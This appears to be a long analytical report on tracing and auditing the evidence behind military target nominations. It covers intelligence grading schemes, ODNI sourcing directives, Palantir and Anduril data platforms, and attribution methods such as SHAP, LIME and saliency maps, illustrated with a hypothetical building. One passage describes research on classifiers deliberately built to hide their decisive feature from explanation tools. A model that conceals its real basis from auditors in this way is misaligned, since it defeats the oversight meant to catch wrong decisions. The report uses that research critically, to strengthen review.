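Defenders of the Admiralty code usually cite its speed. According to Pangea Research, a reader who sees B2 knows at once that the source has a strong record and that the information fits other reports but nobody has independently confirmed it. This helps someone who has 20 targets to review in one session. The captains' agreement on the order of the grades also helps, because a reviewer who only wants to know which item to question first doesn't need an exact probability.

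But reading a grade is much quicker than assigning one. Ringel and colleagues describe an attempt to help graders with two flow charts of yes-or-no questions, one taken from the field manual and one that used suggestions from instructors at an Army intelligence school. Graders who used the charts were no faster or more accurate than those who didn't. Ringel and colleagues concluded that intelligence staff didn't have time for the two-part scheme even with the charts, and suggested direct probability estimates instead. Research on those estimates was still under way in 1969, so the finding is stronger evidence against the two-part scheme than for probability estimates.

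### Written descriptions in US intelligence analysis

In finished analysis, US intelligence agencies describe their sources in words. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets the rules in Directive 206, which covers sources, and Directive 203, which covers analysis more broadly. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives* dates both current versions to January 2015. ODNI has since made technical amendments to Directive 203's provisions on annual training and the office that hears analysts' complaints.

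Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, provides four ways to present sources:

- A source reference citation is a numbered endnote. Analysts must add one whenever the text cites a source directly or a judgment depends on it. It names the originator and gives the publication date and an identifier with which a reader can find the source.
- An appended reference citation is an optional entry for background material that didn't affect the analysis.
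- A source descriptor is a short account of what makes one source strong or weak, such as its access, motives, possible bias and expertise, or the age of its information.
- A source summary statement covers the sources as a group. It should give their strengths and weaknesses, identify the ones that matter most to the key judgments, and explain which of them meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other.

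These rules address several gaps in the grades. The endnote gives only a publication date, but analysts add a descriptor when the information is much older or newer than the document. E1's descriptor would have to show that the observation is nine years old. The endnote should also cite the most original source usable for analysis. Following that rule for E3 would require an analyst to ask where the partner service got its claim.

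A reader would expect to learn from the summary statement that E2 and E3 share a source. ODNI "strongly encourages" this statement but doesn't require it, so an analyst can cite E2 and E3 correctly in two endnotes without mentioning that both are one person's account.

Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to keep likelihood and confidence separate. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, and each permitted term for it has a range, such as 55–80% for "likely" or "probable" and 80–95% for "very likely". The captains in Samet's experiment had no such ranges, and their estimates for "probably true" varied from a little over one half to 0.90.

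Confidence describes the basis for the judgment, including the amount and quality of source material. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst could write that the militia probably uses Building 17 for storage, then say in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the only recent claim about its use comes from one person. A reviewer who saw only the word "probably" would not know about that weakness.

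### Open-source and AI-generated material

In December 2024, ODNI issued Standard 206-01 for citing public information, commercial data and open-source intelligence. Federal News Network reports that the standard replaced a 2017 document that was not public. The new standard also covers AI, including image classifiers and programs that generate text.

Pangea Research explains that analysts must cite an AI tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed and how far to trust it. For a text generator, these details include the model version and the prompt. For an image classifier, they include the training data, the accuracy rate and the confidence threshold (the score above which the analyst accepts a label). Such a citation would improve on the F3 that the cell gave E5, because the reviewer could see whether anyone had tested the model on buildings like this one.

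Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post for the data company Babel Street, reproduces the standard's sample descriptor for generative AI. The descriptor names the platform and gives the prompt, which asks for a report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. This lets a reader repeat the request but gives no indication of whether the answer was correct.

The standard also says that when a provider isn't the original source of the data, the citation should identify who created or owns it, where it is stored and any changes made to it. Without these details, two companies that sell copies of the same location data could look like independent sources.

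Standard 206-01 covers public and commercial material, so whether it applies to E5 may depend on who took the satellite image. Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is broader and applies to most AI that the intelligence agencies use. It requires agencies to tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Agencies must also keep outputs traceable to inputs "to the maximum extent practicable," and staff must be able to challenge or reject AI findings when appropriate. But an agency may withhold the notice for operational or security reasons, and both are common in targeting.

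### A record for each nomination

These directives may not cover target nominations. Directive 206 applies to types of product that the agencies designate and ODNI places on a central list. A disseminated analytic product, which can be a database, has to come from the analytic part of an intelligence agency or other intelligence element, pass that organization's review and go to readers outside it. So the directives might cover an agency's assessment of Building 17 but not a nomination that a military targeting cell writes from that assessment.

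ODNI's Directive 208 requires all analytic products to follow the sourcing rules, but leaves open whether a nomination is an analytic product. Vetting does include a sourcing check on nominations, but it is much looser than requiring a citation and descriptor for each source.

A command could still use the directives as a model. For each evidence item, the record would contain:

- the original source and an identifier that opens it
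- the date of information and the date of publication
- a descriptor of the source's access, record and possible motives
- the exact statement that the item supports
- for AI output, the model version, its measured accuracy and the threshold
- a saved copy, if the source may change

The saved copy matters because the US target folder draws on live data. Directive 206 already requires agencies to keep a record, usually for at least a year, of any cited source that changes, is short-lived or is outside their systematic storage.

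Much of this could be machine-readable. ODNI's *Source Citations* is a technical format for source references, intended partly to make it easier to trace collected information to the judgments that depend on it. Targeting software that used a similar format could warn a reviewer when an item has no date of information.

The record would also need a likelihood, a confidence level and a summary for the nomination as a whole. For Building 17, the summary might read:

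> The only recent claim that the militia stores supplies here comes from one person, whose account appears in two reports. The database entry is nine years old. The signals hit places a device at or near the building but doesn't show what the building is for. The classifier can't distinguish a militia store from any other store.

A reviewer could read this in less than a minute and would have good reason to send the nomination back, but whoever writes it must already have noticed the common origin. Filling in every field also doesn't prove that the analysis is good. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, examines three tests that intelligence services have used and finds all of them imperfect: whether the analysis met professional standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker.

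ODNI lets an agency issue a product without full sourcing when a crisis or an urgent military operation makes full sourcing infeasible. The agency must then reissue the complete version as soon as feasible, within 30 days at most. If a command adopted the same exception for target nominations, the sources for an urgent target could be added to its file weeks after the strike.

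## Opening the sources behind a target in military data platforms

A reviewer who wants to question a piece of evidence has to be able to open it. Drill-down lets them go from a target on the screen, such as a building, to the sources behind it without leaving the targeting software. How far back they can trace the evidence depends on what the software kept when it imported the data and which fields people had to fill in.

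### Maven Smart System

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the main software of this kind in the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 by using image recognition on drone video, and it now puts intelligence feeds, maps and targeting tools in one place. US combatant commands and the military services use it, and NATO bought a version in 2025. In 2026 the Pentagon moved to make Maven a program of record, a status that gives a system a settled place in the budget but doesn't set a standard for the evidence required for a target.

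How Maven is configured on classified networks isn't public. *TM 30 Advanced Builder*, an unofficial draft manual from a Maven training website, has a section on Target Workbench, Palantir's application for managing targets. This suggests that Maven users have the application, but the manual is attributed to the USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team and its authorship is unverified.

The rest has to come from Palantir's general product publications. Its patents describe designs it may not have installed, and its brochures are sales material. The developer documentation is more reliable because outside programmers need it to write working code. However, a customer can add fields or leave a feature switched off, so a given installation may differ from the documentation.

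### How records become objects

Palantir's software shows reviewers objects, such as a person, a place, an event or a document, instead of rows in a table. An object has properties (a name, an address), attached files, notes and links to other objects. One property may draw on several databases, so the software needs to record where each value came from.

Palantir's *Approaches for managing object data*, a patent with a 2020 filing date, sets out one method:

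1. The software reads a value from an outside source and stores it as a "fragment."
2. It gives the fragment a data source record. This identifies the object and property that the value belongs to, the source it came from, and the list of people who may see it.
3. It computes a hash of the value, a short code that is the same whenever the content is the same.
4. It merges fragments that have the same hash and the same access list into a single record on the object.

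In the patent's example, several databases hold the name "Bob Jones" for one person. The older approach kept a separate record for each copy of the name. In the new approach, the object has one record for all the copies that share an access list, and users can inspect that record to find each copy's original source.

Suppose E1, E2 and E3 each give Building 17's function as "militia store". E1 and E2 share an access list, and the partner service has put E3 on a stricter one. The software merges E1 and E2 but keeps E3 separate, so a reviewer cleared for both lists sees two records.

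The number of records matches the number of origins for the claim, but the evidence is grouped wrongly. One record combines E1 and E2, which have different origins, and the other contains E3, which comes from the same person as E2. If the reviewer discounted E3 after learning that the partner's source was a liar, the combined record would still look sound, although half of its support, E2, came from the same liar.

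The method isn't meant to find common origins. Matching hashes can show that two values are identical, but not that one person supplied both. Comparing hashes can also miss a match when the wording differs slightly, as with "militia store" and "militia storage".

Withdrawn information is also a problem. When a source deletes a fragment, the software checks whether other fragments still support the same record and, if any do, leaves the object unchanged. If the officer who wrote E2 withdrew the report, the building's function would still read "militia store" because of the nine-year-old entry. A reviewer would have to open the merged record to notice that its only recent support was gone.

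### What a reviewer can open

Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a product brochure, describes a board on which each target is a card that moves through columns as staff work on it. According to Palantir's *Create Target*, a page for developers, the default columns are, in order, identified target, prioritized, in coordination, in execution and complete. Customers can rename them to match their own procedure.

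Each card opens into several tabs. The profile tab holds general information, and the intelligence tab holds detections, documents and photographs that people have attached. The approvals feature sets who must approve a sensitive target. The activities tab lists changes to the target, such as a move from one column to another.

Two more developer pages, Palantir's *Create Target Intel Target* and Palantir's *Facility*, give the published formats for an attached evidence item and for a building. With these, it is possible to work out what should come back when a reviewer opens each part of the Building 17 nomination:

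| What the reviewer opens | What it can contain | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The target | Name, stage, description, location, aimpoints | The link to the building, which is optional |
| An item of intelligence | Name, discipline (such as signals or human intelligence), type, a time | The source and the confidence, which are both optional |
| The reasoning behind an automated detection | Algorithm, model, prompts, a written reason, a time | All of it, because the block is optional |
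| The building | Identifier, location, function, operational status, allegiance | A source or date for any of these, since the format has no such properties |
| The activities tab | Changes to the target | Reasons for the changes, which the brochure doesn't mention |

The optional source field matters most. A member of the targeting cell could attach E3 with only a name, discipline, type and time, and the software would accept it. The reviewer would see a human-intelligence report with nothing to show that it came from a partner service or who that service had talked to. A command could make the field mandatory in its own procedures or forms, but the published format doesn't require it.

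The time field, "validTime," is mandatory. That is better than the US database's date field, which changes when someone rewords a remark. But the documentation doesn't define validTime further, so for E1 a user might enter either the date of the observation nine years ago or the date a clerk last edited the entry.

The format for a building has the opposite weakness, because the published version has a function field with no date beside it. For Building 17, the whole case depends on that field. The format is an interface, a minimum set of properties that different kinds of object share, and a customer can add others.

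Palantir's *Intelligence*, which gives the general format for intelligence objects, records confidence as a number and requires users to convert every other grading system to a scale of 1 to 5. Converting a two-character Admiralty grade to a single number loses information, because a doubtful source with a confirmed story (D1) and a good source with a doubtful story (B4) could both end up near the middle. F and 6, which mean that the grader couldn't judge, have no obvious equivalent on the scale. The format also doesn't state whether 1 or 5 is best, and 1 is the best grade in the Admiralty code.

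The block for automated detections is more detailed. In Palantir's sample record, a language model has flagged a site, and the record includes the model's name and version, its instructions and the time. The reason given is "unusual heat signatures detected in the area." A reviewer would want to see the heat image, but the sample block has no link to one. They would have to find it among the attached intelligence, if someone attached it.

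In Palantir's *Target*, a target is a planned attempt to have some effect on an entity, and it must link to exactly one entity. The format has no property for evidence, so a reviewer using only this format would go from the target to Building 17, and from there to any intelligence linked to the building. This could bring up everything the platform holds about the building, including reports that the cell never read. Those reports might be useful, since they could include contrary evidence, but the reviewer still couldn't tell which items the cell based its nomination on. Items on the Target Workbench intelligence tab are closer to an evidence record, because someone chose to put them there.

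### Warnings about old intelligence and protected sites

According to the brochure, Target Workbench can warn users about the "decay time of intelligence" and connect to a no-strike list. These are the two features most likely to stop a bad nomination without the reviewer having to investigate, and both depend on data from elsewhere.

An age warning for E1 would work only if the software measured age from the observation, not the last edit. Palantir's data formats also include a *Target Selection Standard* with fields for accuracy and timeliness, so a command could presumably set different limits for different kinds of target. The limits might need to differ because a report about a truck may be useless after nine hours, while one about a bridge may still be good after nine years.

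A check against the no-strike list can only return what is on the list, and a protected building can be left off if the target database records its function incorrectly. The reviewer would then see no warning, and could easily take its absence as confirmation from a separate check.

### Dataset lineage and decision lineage

Foundry, Palantir's general data platform, can graph the datasets and processing steps that produced a table. Engineers use these graphs to find out why a table is wrong or which other tables a broken feed will affect. A reviewer could use one to confirm that Building 17's function came from the target database through a cleaning step and a join. To trace it back to the observation behind E1, the reviewer would need a pointer attached to that individual value, and the feed may never have included one.

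In *Connecting AI to Decisions with the Palantir Ontology*, Palantir's chief architect, Krishnaswamy, makes the broader claim that the company's software automatically captures "decision lineage," a record of when someone made a decision, which version of the data it rested on and which application they used. His worked example is a fictional medical equipment manufacturer that runs short of material for surgical masks.

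The data version would be valuable to an investigator, who can't rely on a target folder built from live data, which may have changed since. With decision lineage, the investigator could in principle recover what the function field contained at the time of approval. But the recorded time, data version and application name don't explain why the commander approved.

Palantir's *Action log*, a page of Foundry documentation, describes logging that customers must switch on for each type of action. An action is a form or button that changes objects, such as one that approves a target. Once logging is on, every successful submission creates an entry with the user, the time, the version of the action and the identifiers of the changed objects. An administrator can also block actions that edit a given type of object unless those actions are logged.

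The log has several gaps that would matter in targeting:

- It doesn't cover anything submitted before someone switched it on.
- It omits failed submissions, which a separate tool counts.
- It misses changes that bypass actions, such as a direct write to the underlying data. Another feature, edit history, can record those.
- It leaves out fields that refer to images and other media.
- If a field lets the user pick several objects at once, the log can't store those objects' properties.

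The last two gaps would affect a sensible design, such as an approval form that asked reviewers to attach the photograph they had checked and tick the reports that had persuaded them. The log would omit the photograph and couldn't store the dates or grades of the ticked reports, so the designer would have to save this information some other way.

A designer could have the log record a reason for each approval by adding a mandatory text box to the approval form and choosing to log what people type. Without that, the entry for Building 17 would show which officer approved the target and when. It would look the same whether the officer had spent an hour on the evidence or approved the target without reading it. The log would probably show if one click had approved 20 targets, though, because in Palantir's example, a user closing ten alerts together produces a single entry with links to all ten.

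Opening a document doesn't edit anything, so it doesn't appear in this log. A reply in *Foundry*, a thread on Palantir's community forum, directs people who ask about use of the platform to the audit logs, which are separate records. An investigator would look there for signs that anyone had opened E1. Palantir's *Audit logs* encourages customers to collect and monitor these logs themselves, so their usefulness after a strike depends partly on what the military kept.

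All of this describes Foundry, but the identifiers in the Target Workbench documentation belong to Gotham, Palantir's platform for defense and intelligence. The public material doesn't show that an approval in Target Workbench creates a Foundry action log.

### Anduril's Lattice

Anduril, another US defense company, makes Lattice, which combines feeds from radars, cameras, drones and other sensors into a shared live map. Unlike a target folder, Lattice mostly tracks things as they move, so it is more relevant to targets found during operations than to a building on a planned list.

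Everything on the map is an entity, made up of components such as location, classification and sensor data. Anduril's *Entity* describes a provenance component for "the primary data source." This component can hold the name of the integration (the program that sent the data), the data type, an identifier at the source, a time, and a description, which for a human user is an email address. The newer developer guide, Anduril's *Entities overview*, requires only the integration's name.

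If a camera tower and a drone both detect a truck outside Building 17, Lattice can correlate the two detections, which means treating them as one truck. One entity becomes the primary, which represents the set, and the other becomes a secondary. Someone who looks only at the primary will see one source, but the primary lists its secondaries by identifier, so a reviewer or a program can look up the other detection and read its provenance.

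Lattice also records who or what made the match and whether it was manual or automatic. If the camera and the drone had seen two different trucks, an operator could separate them, and Lattice would save that decision and stop the automatic process from joining them again. Palantir's patent on source records has no direct equivalent to this safeguard against wrong merges.

A correlation can be local to one node (a single installation in the network) or spread to all of them. Two headquarters may therefore see different detections behind the same truck. A reviewer who calls a colleague at another site to check might unknowingly be discussing different evidence.

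Users can override some of an entity's fields, including whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile. Anduril's *Entities overview* gives the example of an operator who marks a track as hostile under standing procedures, and notes that this person doesn't have to be the one who produced the entity. The override records the field, the new value, and the time and source of the request, but it has no field for the reason. A reviewer who sees "hostile" can find out whom to ask, but that person has to be available and remember the reason.

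Anduril defines the time field in the provenance component as the time when the source last modified the data, and adds that it should generally be the time at which the data was valid. These two times can conflict, because Lattice ignores an update unless its time is later than the previous one. An integration that corrects a spelling mistake in a truck's record therefore has to send a newer time, even if no sensor has seen the truck since yesterday. Tracked objects have a separate field for the latest measurement, and a reviewer who wants the date of information should look there.

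The larger problem for investigators is history, because the part of Lattice that serves the live map provides only the current state. Lattice deletes most entities when they expire, which happens within 30 days unless the integration keeps extending the expiry time or marks the entity as permanent. Even a permanent entity doesn't come back after a restart if nobody has republished it in the previous five minutes. A force that wants to know afterwards what the map showed would have to record the stream of updates separately.

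### Recording the source of each component

A single provenance component works poorly when parts of an entity come from different sources. For example, a truck's position might come from radar, its type from an image classifier and its hostile label from an operator.

Project-Q's *hydra* (2026) is an open-source program for much the same work as Lattice. A related code package, *meta* (2026), attaches provenance to each component. For every one it can record:

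- whether the software calculated the value, and which routine did so
- whether the value came from a saved file when the system started
- the identity of whoever wrote it
- the node where the change began
- the time of writing

These are separate fields. The documentation says the designers avoided a single "source" field, which in other designs may mean a sensor, a program, a user or a computer, depending on who filled it in. With this format, a reviewer could see that radar had updated the truck's position ten seconds ago, while the hostile label was six hours old and came from one operator.

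The format still falls short of an evidence record. If a routine calculated the value, the record identifies the routine but doesn't list its inputs, so a reader can trace the value back only one step. The record has no field for confidence or a reason. The package is missing from the latest version of its software module, so the design may already have changed.

### Sources that the reviewer may not open

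All of these products have access rules. Each of Palantir's source records has an access list, and Anduril can classify every field separately. These controls protect human sources and let partners share material they would otherwise hold back.

Access restrictions also mean that two reviewers can open the same target and see different evidence. A reviewer who isn't on the partner's list can't open E3. That does little harm here, since E3 adds almost nothing to E2. It would be much worse if the partner held a recent photograph of families entering Building 17 under the same restriction, because the reviewer would see the evidence for the strike and none of the evidence against it.

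If the software replaced a hidden item with a line such as "one further item, held by the partner service", the reviewer would know whom to call, whereas a blank would give them no reason to think anything was missing. Palantir's patent doesn't make clear which of these a user sees. For some sources, even the placeholder would reveal too much, because it would confirm that the partner has someone near the building.

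Restrictions can also hide a target's progress. In an example from the Target Workbench brochure, an imagery analyst sees only the columns for targets under investigation and targets sent for approval. An analyst who later finds a playground in a new image of Building 17 might not be able to see on the board that the target has already moved to execution.

Access controls also affect the object's history. Under the design in Palantir's patent, if someone tightens the access list on a value and then deletes it, the history must not show the value with the old access list still applied. This prevents leaks, but an investigator with only the original level of access could open the history of Building 17 and find no sign that the value had ever been there.

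## Dividing a target score among its inputs

A reviewer who has opened all five items behind Building 17 may still not know which ones the case depends on. The US vetting form doesn't record this. If software has turned the evidence into a score, a contribution breakdown can help by dividing the score among the items, sources or measurements that produced it.

How far a reviewer can rely on the breakdown depends on how the software computed the score. If the software combined the evidence with a simple rule, the breakdown is part of the calculation itself. A neural network's breakdown usually comes from a separate method, which probes the network from outside or traces its calculations, and it can be wrong.

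### Likelihood ratios

The simplest breakdown by source uses likelihood ratios. An item's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that item if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose militia-linked devices turn up at or near 60% of militia stores and 20% of other buildings in the area. The likelihood ratio of E4 is then 3. An item with a ratio of 1 doesn't favor either side, and an item with a ratio below 1 counts against the hypothesis.

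The calculation uses odds instead of probabilities. Odds of 1 to 10 mean one chance in eleven, or about 9%. Each new item changes the odds like this:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The cell can multiply the ratios for several items together if the items are conditionally independent. This means that among militia stores, seeing one item doesn't make the others any more or less likely, and the same is true among other buildings.

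When numbers are multiplied together, their contributions are hard to compare. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, as *Impact of model choice on LR assessment* (2015) points out for forensic evidence. Statisticians call the logarithm of a likelihood ratio the weight of evidence. The final log odds are the prior log odds plus the weight of each item of evidence, so each weight is the amount that item contributes to the total. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) uses these weights to explain the outputs of machine-learning models.

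Suppose the targeting cell starts with prior odds of 1 to 10 that Building 17 is a militia store and assigns these ratios, all of which are invented:

| Item | Likelihood ratio | Weight (base-10 logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| E1, database entry | 5 | 0.70 |
| E2, human source | 4 | 0.60 |
| E3, partner report | 4 | 0.60 |
| E4, signals hit | 3 | 0.48 |
| E5, classifier label | 2 | 0.30 |

The ratios multiply to 480, which raises the odds from 1 to 10 to 48 to 1, a probability of 98%.

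E4 had the best Admiralty grade of the five but has only the fourth-largest weight here, because a likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports or counts against the hypothesis.

### Counting one source twice

E2 and E3 aren't conditionally independent, because both repeat the same person's statement. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) gives the rule for such cases. The weight of two items together is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first. Once the cell has E2, an exact repetition is just as likely whether or not the building is a militia store. E3 therefore has a ratio of 1 and a weight of zero. (It deserves slightly more if the partner service spoke to the source separately.)

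E1 has a different problem, which is its age. If buildings in the area change hands often, a nine-year-old observation may be almost no evidence of present use, and its ratio also drops to 1.

| How the cell treats the evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All five items as presented | 48 to 1 | 98% |
| E3 counts for nothing | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| E1 counts for nothing | 9.6 to 1 | 91% |
| E3 and E1 both count for nothing | 2.4 to 1 | 71% |

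If only one flaw is corrected, the probability stays above 90%, so a reviewer who found only one might reasonably approve the nomination. With both corrected, there is nearly a 30% chance that the building is something else.

The breakdown should show E2 and E3 as one contribution under their source's name. Otherwise the software has to credit whichever report it processed first, and the other looks worthless only because it was processed later.

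In practice, most likelihood ratios would be estimates, because nobody has a large, checked sample of militia stores from which to count how often each kind of evidence appears. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) treats the ratio as belonging to the person who assessed the probabilities. On that view, the evidence record should name the analyst who estimated each ratio, and a reviewer should be able to substitute another value. Changing E1's ratio from 1 to 2, for example, would raise the final probability from 71% to 83%.

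A ratio also depends on the alternative hypothesis. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) notes that the framework works with any rival hypothesis, not just the negation. The label in E5 might strongly favor "militia store" over "private house" but not favor it over "ordinary warehouse" at all. A ratio of 2 against "not a militia store" combines these comparisons, and it would mislead a reviewer who is mainly worried that the building is an ordinary warehouse.

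Finally, a breakdown can divide the score only among items that someone entered, so the table does not show the unopened photograph of families at Building 17 or its possible effect. If that photograph had a ratio of 1:20, it would reduce the odds from 2.4:1 to 0.12:1, a probability of 11%.

### Shapley values

Many models don't add up weights. A neural network might give a high score only when a certain kind of image and certain phone data occur together, so neither input has a fixed contribution. The best-known way to divide such a score comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for sharing a group's winnings among players who may win more together than separately. SHAP, a popular family of software methods, applies this idea by treating the inputs as the players and the score as the winnings.

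The idea is to add the inputs one at a time, note how much each one changes the score when it arrives, and average over every possible order. For input i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score when the model has only the inputs in S, so the last bracket is the change in score when i is added. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

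Suppose a model scores buildings from two inputs, imagery and phone data. It gives one building a score of 0.10 with neither input, 0.40 with imagery alone, 0.20 with phone data alone and 0.90 with both.

| Order | Imagery adds | Phone data adds |
|---|---|---|
| Imagery, then phone data | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Phone data, then imagery | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The two values add up to 0.80, the difference between the baseline of 0.10 and the score of 0.90. Without the phone data, the model gives the building a score of 0.40. A reviewer who distrusts that data could easily misread the breakdown, subtract the phone data's 0.30 from 0.90, and conclude that the building would still score 0.60. This is wrong because half of the 0.80 appears only when the two inputs occur together, and the Shapley method splits that half equally between them. If the command's threshold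 were 0.50, the reviewer would approve a target that no longer qualified.

Exact Shapley values also require a lot of computation. Five inputs have 32 combinations, and 30 inputs have more than a billion, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

### What "absent" means

Most models can't run with an input missing, so to get a score for "imagery alone," the software has to replace the phone data with other values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual substitutes, including zeros, the population average and samples from the training data. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that people who report a result should state them.

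The choice of baseline can reverse which input appears to matter more. Suppose the baseline of 0.10 above represents an average building. An analyst could instead compare Building 17 with an average warehouse, which has typical phone data and scores 0.30. Replacing only the warehouse's image with Building 17's raises the score to 0.40, while replacing only the phone data raises it to 0.80. Replacing both still gives 0.90. Imagery now accounts for 0.10 of the increase and phone data for 0.50.

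Both breakdowns are correct. Imagery largely explains why the model rates Building 17 above an average building, and phone data largely explains why the model rates it above an average warehouse. A reviewer needs to know a chart's baseline to see which comparison it explains, and the comparison with warehouses is probably more useful here.

Dividing a score is also difficult when its inputs are related. Software can fill in a missing input without regard to the others, which may create impossible cases, such as the image of a school with the phone traffic of a barracks. It can instead fill in values that fit the inputs still present, but this can give credit to an input the model never uses, just because it correlates with one the model does use. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent of one another.

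### LIME and artificial inputs

LIME, an older alternative to SHAP, also works by changing the inputs. It creates many altered copies of a case, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For Building 17, LIME might randomly vary the number of militia-linked devices and the roof area, then report which change affected the score more.

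LIME and SHAP therefore test the model mostly on artificial cases, and a model may behave differently on those than on real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers for crime and credit data that were designed to decide real cases by a single sensitive feature, such as race or gender, without the explanations revealing it. Depending on the dataset and the version, 91–100% of the LIME explanations and 67–100% of the SHAP explanations failed to rank the decisive feature first. Fooling SHAP made the classifiers less consistent, and their decisions matched those based on the sensitive feature alone in only 75–91% of cases.

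A military buyer should therefore not accept a vendor's SHAP charts as an audit of the vendor's own model. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a more robust method, but a buyer who controls the test data and can run the model on real cases can check it more directly.

Explanations can also change without any bad intent. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of replacing exact ages with stepped values while leaving the classifier unchanged. The predicted class changed in only 0.8–5.8% of cases, but in 45–94%, depending on the conditions, the SHAP attribution changed a lot while the predicted class stayed the same. Targeting software might show a similar effect if it stored the age of a report in whole years instead of days.

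### Heat maps from gradients

For images, analysts often use gradient methods. These look inside the network and calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The result is a heat map, also known as a saliency map, laid over the picture. Several versions exist:

- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image.
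- GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer of the network, which gives a coarser map of regions.
- Guided BackProp discards negative values while working backward through the network, which tends to give crisp, convincing outlines.

A convincing outline may have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that explains the network should then change a great deal. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed this test. The maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided BackProp with GradCAM, barely changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no trained model.

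Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, and the same methods passed and failed as before. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomized the weights, a person could still make out the bird in the map, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer resembled the original, a change that an analyst judging the map by eye would have missed.

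Later work has weakened the case for using the random-weight test to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that pure noise scores very well on the test, since two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also found that Guided BackProp, which fails the test, did better than plain gradients when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the score. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results depend on the task and that Guided BackProp passes a modified version of the test. By 2026, researchers were using the test as one diagnostic among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 between a new method's maps from before and after three layers lost their learned weights, and treats this as a sign of low sensitivity rather than a reason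 to discard the method.

The suspicion about edges has held up better. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each. For one group of networks, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to tell them apart. For another group, half of each had it, which made it useless. A third group was trained on pictures without it.

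The first group learned the shortcut. Its performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being a clue, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All five attribution methods in the study highlighted the watermark for every group, though heat maps that showed what a network had learned should have highlighted it mainly for the first. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area, while what the network had learned about watermarks explained at most 3%.

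The study used images of pets and didn't include GradCAM, but it still gives a reviewer good reason to be careful with a heat map of Building 17 that highlights a truck parked at the door. The map may highlight the truck because the classifier relied on it, or only because the truck has sharp edges.

### Deletion and retraining

Deleting the pixels a heat map ranks highest is the most obvious way to test it, but the score may collapse only because a picture full of holes is unlike anything the network saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by deleting pixels at random. A network that recognized 76.7% of ordinary pictures recognized only 0.5% when they replaced 90% of the pixels with a uniform value. A new network, trained from the start on pictures with the same damage, reached 63.5%.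 Most of the collapse therefore happened because the pictures were unfamiliar, not because information was lost.

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a fairer test. They deleted the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained new networks and compared the results with those from random deletion. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided BackProp did no better than random. Two methods that combine many noisy maps did much better.

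Retraining has flaws too, because the new network isn't the one the reviewer wants to understand, and it may find the same information elsewhere in the picture. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that the test also favors blurry maps. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, but one kind of blurring improved the score in 74 of 81 comparisons and another in 76. On a set of bird pictures, a retrained network had 71% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% after one random rectangle of the same size was removed. The test treats lower accuracy as a sign of a better explanation, so it would rate the rectangle far higher even though both removals were arbitrary.

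The result of a deletion test also depends on what replaces the deleted inputs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the criticism that a test will favor methods that use the same replacement internally, and adds that such tests leave out the people who have to use the attribution maps.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, November 2026) proved that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Two of these measures are sufficiency, which is whether the highlighted inputs alone keep the score high, and comprehensiveness, which is whether the score falls without them. Suppose the model scoring Building 17 counts the human source's claim once, however many reports repeat it, and a breakdown highlights E2. The breakdown does well on sufficiency because E2 alone supplies the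 claim, but badly on comprehensiveness because the score doesn't fall when E2 is removed and E3 remains.

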